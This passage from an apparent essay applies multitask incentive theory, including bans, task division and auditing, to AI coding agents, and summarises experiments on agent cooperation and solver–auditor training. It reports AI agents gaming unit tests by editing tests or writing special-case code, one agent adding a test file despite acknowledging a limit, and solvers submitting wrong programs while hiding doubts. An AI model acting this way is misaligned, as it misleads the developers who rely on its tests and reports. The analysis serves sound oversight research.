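| Poor (rσ² = 4) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Ban calls |

The ban gives up some value, because half an hour of calls would be worth more than half an hour of work. But a worker with such a small bonus wouldn't stop making calls after half an hour. Holmström and Milgrom also show that it may be better to ban the more valuable of two activities if it tempts the worker to spend too long on it.

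They suggest this explains why a salesperson on commission has more freedom during business hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They also cite Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. An employer can stop its own salespeople from selling other firms' products. But the same pattern fits Proposition 2, in which employment matters because the firm owns its customers' goodwill, so it doesn't confirm the theory of bans in particular.

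### Permissions for a coding agent

Coding agents often work under restrictions too. For example, agents in the test setup of *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) have a planning mode that lets them read files but not change them. The coding agent in the running example could have permission to read the tests but not edit them. Restricting permissions is more reliable than instructing the agent, since *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged a limit on changing tests but still added a file to the test folder.

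A developer most needs to restrict test editing when training is strong. Editing a test benefits the agent only through its score, so stronger training makes it more attractive. A phone call, by contrast, is worth the same to a worker whatever her bonus, so a larger bonus draws her back to work and makes a restriction on calls less necessary.

The restriction also makes strong training more useful. In the earlier example of a harder task, training with β = 0.2 raised proper passes only to 15%, because most passes broke an instruction. If permissions had made those attempts fail, the same training would have raised proper passes to 60%.

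But a permission works only if the system can distinguish the forbidden action from the agent's legitimate work. The system can detect a change to a test file, but a file permission can't block special code for the tested dates, because that code goes into the same function the agent has to repair. A ban on editing tests also prevents the agent from correcting an incorrect test.

Banning an activity also doesn't make the agent document its work. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker who can't make personal calls spends the time on her employer's task because her total hours stay the same. A language model that uses fewer tokens on one activity has no similar reason to use more on documentation.

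### Who should do which task?

Propositions 5 to 7 cover how to divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer has a separate, noisy measure of each task, and each worker's cost of effort depends only on her total hours.

By Proposition 5, two workers should never share responsibility for a task. To get a worker to do even part of a task, the employer must set a bonus rate equal to the marginal cost of her time, so if two workers share the task, both bear the risk of its noisy measure. Suppose they share two equally noisy tasks. If each takes one whole task instead, each worker's hours and the time spent on each task can stay the same, but their combined risk premium halves.

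In Proposition 6, workers have different total hours, and the one who works less should take the tasks that are hardest to measure. Her marginal cost of effort is lower, so a smaller bonus is enough for each task, and a smaller bonus exposes her to less risk. Under Proposition 7, even identical workers should have different jobs. If they start with equal hours, moving a little work away from the worker with the noisier tasks hardly changes the total cost of effort, but it lowers her bonus and so reduces the total risk.

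Suppose there are eight one-hour tasks, five with exact measures and three with noisy ones (rσ² = 1 for each). Working T hours costs a worker T²/8, so her bonus has to be T/4 per hour.

| Division of the tasks (illustrative) | Bonuses per hour | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours each | 1 and 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| One worker does the three noisy tasks, the other the five exact ones | 0.75 and 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.84 | 5.09 |

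Risk has no equivalent in training, so this saving doesn't carry over to AI agents. But separating the tasks also prevents neglect, whatever the worker's attitude to risk. Even a tiny bonus for speed made the home contractor abandon care, but if someone else provides the care for a fixed wage, the bonus can't take time away from it.

Holmström and Milgrom call their results on job design a first pass. They assume that employers can group tasks freely, which they admit is an exaggeration. Quality and quantity, for example, often can't be separated, because a worker on a piece rate may always be able to save time by taking less care. Their results could also change if tasks are large, the errors in measuring them are related, or doing one task makes another easier.

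### Which duties can a second agent take over?

Suppose one agent fixes the bug and a second agent documents the change and writes the report. The developer can train the fixing agent hard on the unit tests and leave the reporting agent close to its reference policy. Each has its own token budget, so tokens spent on documentation no longer reduce the chance of passing the tests. The two agents also need separate parameters, because otherwise training on the tests could still change how the reporting agent writes.

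| Duty | Can the reporting agent take it over? | What the fixing agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the public interface unchanged | No, it can only check the result | Choose a repair that doesn't affect other people's programs |
| Document the change | Mostly | Explain why it chose this repair |
| Report honestly what it could not do | Partly | Admit what it skipped or guessed |

Preserving the interface is an aspect of quality that can't be separated from quantity, because the agent that chooses a repair also determines whether the interface changes. The reporting agent could compare the public functions before and after the repair, but this would protect the interface during training only if the result affected the fixing agent's score. In that case, the developer would have broadened the grader as well as divided the work.

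Honest reporting can only partly be handed to a separate agent. The reporting agent can run the program and list what still fails. It can also read the fixing agent's transcript, but this may not show that the fixing agent was guessing. The fixing agent therefore still has to pass on its doubts, and if nobody scores this, it becomes a new unmeasured duty.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that the agent that makes something should not also approve it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which a tester can run the coder's program but can't read its source code, and only the tester can approve the final submission. The coder receives written feedback and the names of failed tests, but not the test files, which makes it harder to write special code for the tests. But the coder then depends on the tester for useful feedback.

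### Will one agent make an effort for another?

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant tested whether language models make an effort that mainly benefits another agent. Two agents each choose from their own list of options with known values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer a simple question for 0.35 points, or skip the question and give up 0.10 points to look up its partner's unsafe option and post a warning. An agent gets 0.15 points for choosing its own best safe option, and each gets another 0.50 if both do so.

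In a controlled version, a script played the partner, so the team succeeded only if the model did the lookup. Success earned the two agents 1 point between them, and doing the lookup took 0.45 points from the model in fees and lost reward. The lookup therefore always benefited the team, but it left the model better off only if the model's share of that point was above 45%. Malenfant varied the share and the fee, and each model made 3,015 decisions.

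The table's first column of results covers only the decisions where the lookup would have lowered the model's own payoff. The other two columns come from the full game, in which copies of the same model played both agents.

| Model | Lookups against its own interest, controlled version | Lookups, full game | Team success, full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 44% | 20% |
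| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46% | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70% | 51% | 22% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 98% | 27% | 0% |

The models understood the payoffs, answering at least 99.7% of questions about them correctly. Sol and Nemotron helped only when doing so raised their own payoff, much as economic theory predicts for a self-interested worker. Fable often wrote that it would not accept an unsafe outcome for a small private gain. Its effort went unrewarded but did not quite meet the definition of willing work used here, because the instructions told the model to maximize its own payoff.

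Agents' generosity in the controlled version did not predict well how they did in the full game. In the full game, a lookup benefited an agent only if its partner was at least 90% likely to do its part, so the agents also had to trust each other. Fable and Muse also often gave answers in the wrong format, which accounts for some of their failures.

Adding agents made cooperation harder. When the group grew from two to ten, Opus's lookup rate fell from 90% to 15%. Sol's rate was still 96%, but its team succeeded only 69% of the time because one wrong choice made the whole team fail. A developer who divides a job among many agents faces a similar risk if the result depends on every handover.

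Rewarding the team's result didn't reliably protect the help either. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite Muse's instructions for higher scores. Its team success rose to 100%, but its lookups fell to 0.3%. Muse had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%. Another method used cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and gave credit for lookups only when they improved the result. This brought both lookups and success to 100%, and success stayed there without the pattern.

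These experiments measure how models respond to payoffs stated in a prompt. An agent whose habits come from training on unit tests might pass on its doubts more readily, or less, than these experiments suggest.

### Does a separate checker keep checking?

A checker also needs a reason to do its job. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that can gain from misbehaving and an auditor that decides whether to check its work. If the solver nearly always behaves, the auditor finds little and has less reason to check. The game has one equilibrium, in which:

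chance of a check = solver's gain from misbehaving / solver's loss if caught

chance of good behavior = (reward for a catch − cost of checking) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

Suppose the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 4 if caught. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 25% of the time. If the developer doubles the loss to 8, checks fall to 12.5% and the solver misbehaves as often as before, because its equilibrium behavior depends only on the auditor's rewards. Training may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted both agents' rewards during training.

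The experiment used a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or declined the problem, and the auditor could write one test to expose a bug. The table shows the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program.

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, two versions with fixed rewards | 60.8% and 59.8% |
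| Solver and auditor, adjusted rewards | 28.6% |

Adding an auditor therefore made little difference until the rewards also changed. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, and part of the improvement came from the solver declining more problems. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with adjusted rewards submitted wrong programs for 57%, versus 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. It also solved fewer problems.

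Declining to submit a doubtful program is a simple form of honesty about one's own work. The auditor couldn't decline on the solver's behalf, but the solver declined more often when both agents' rewards changed during training.
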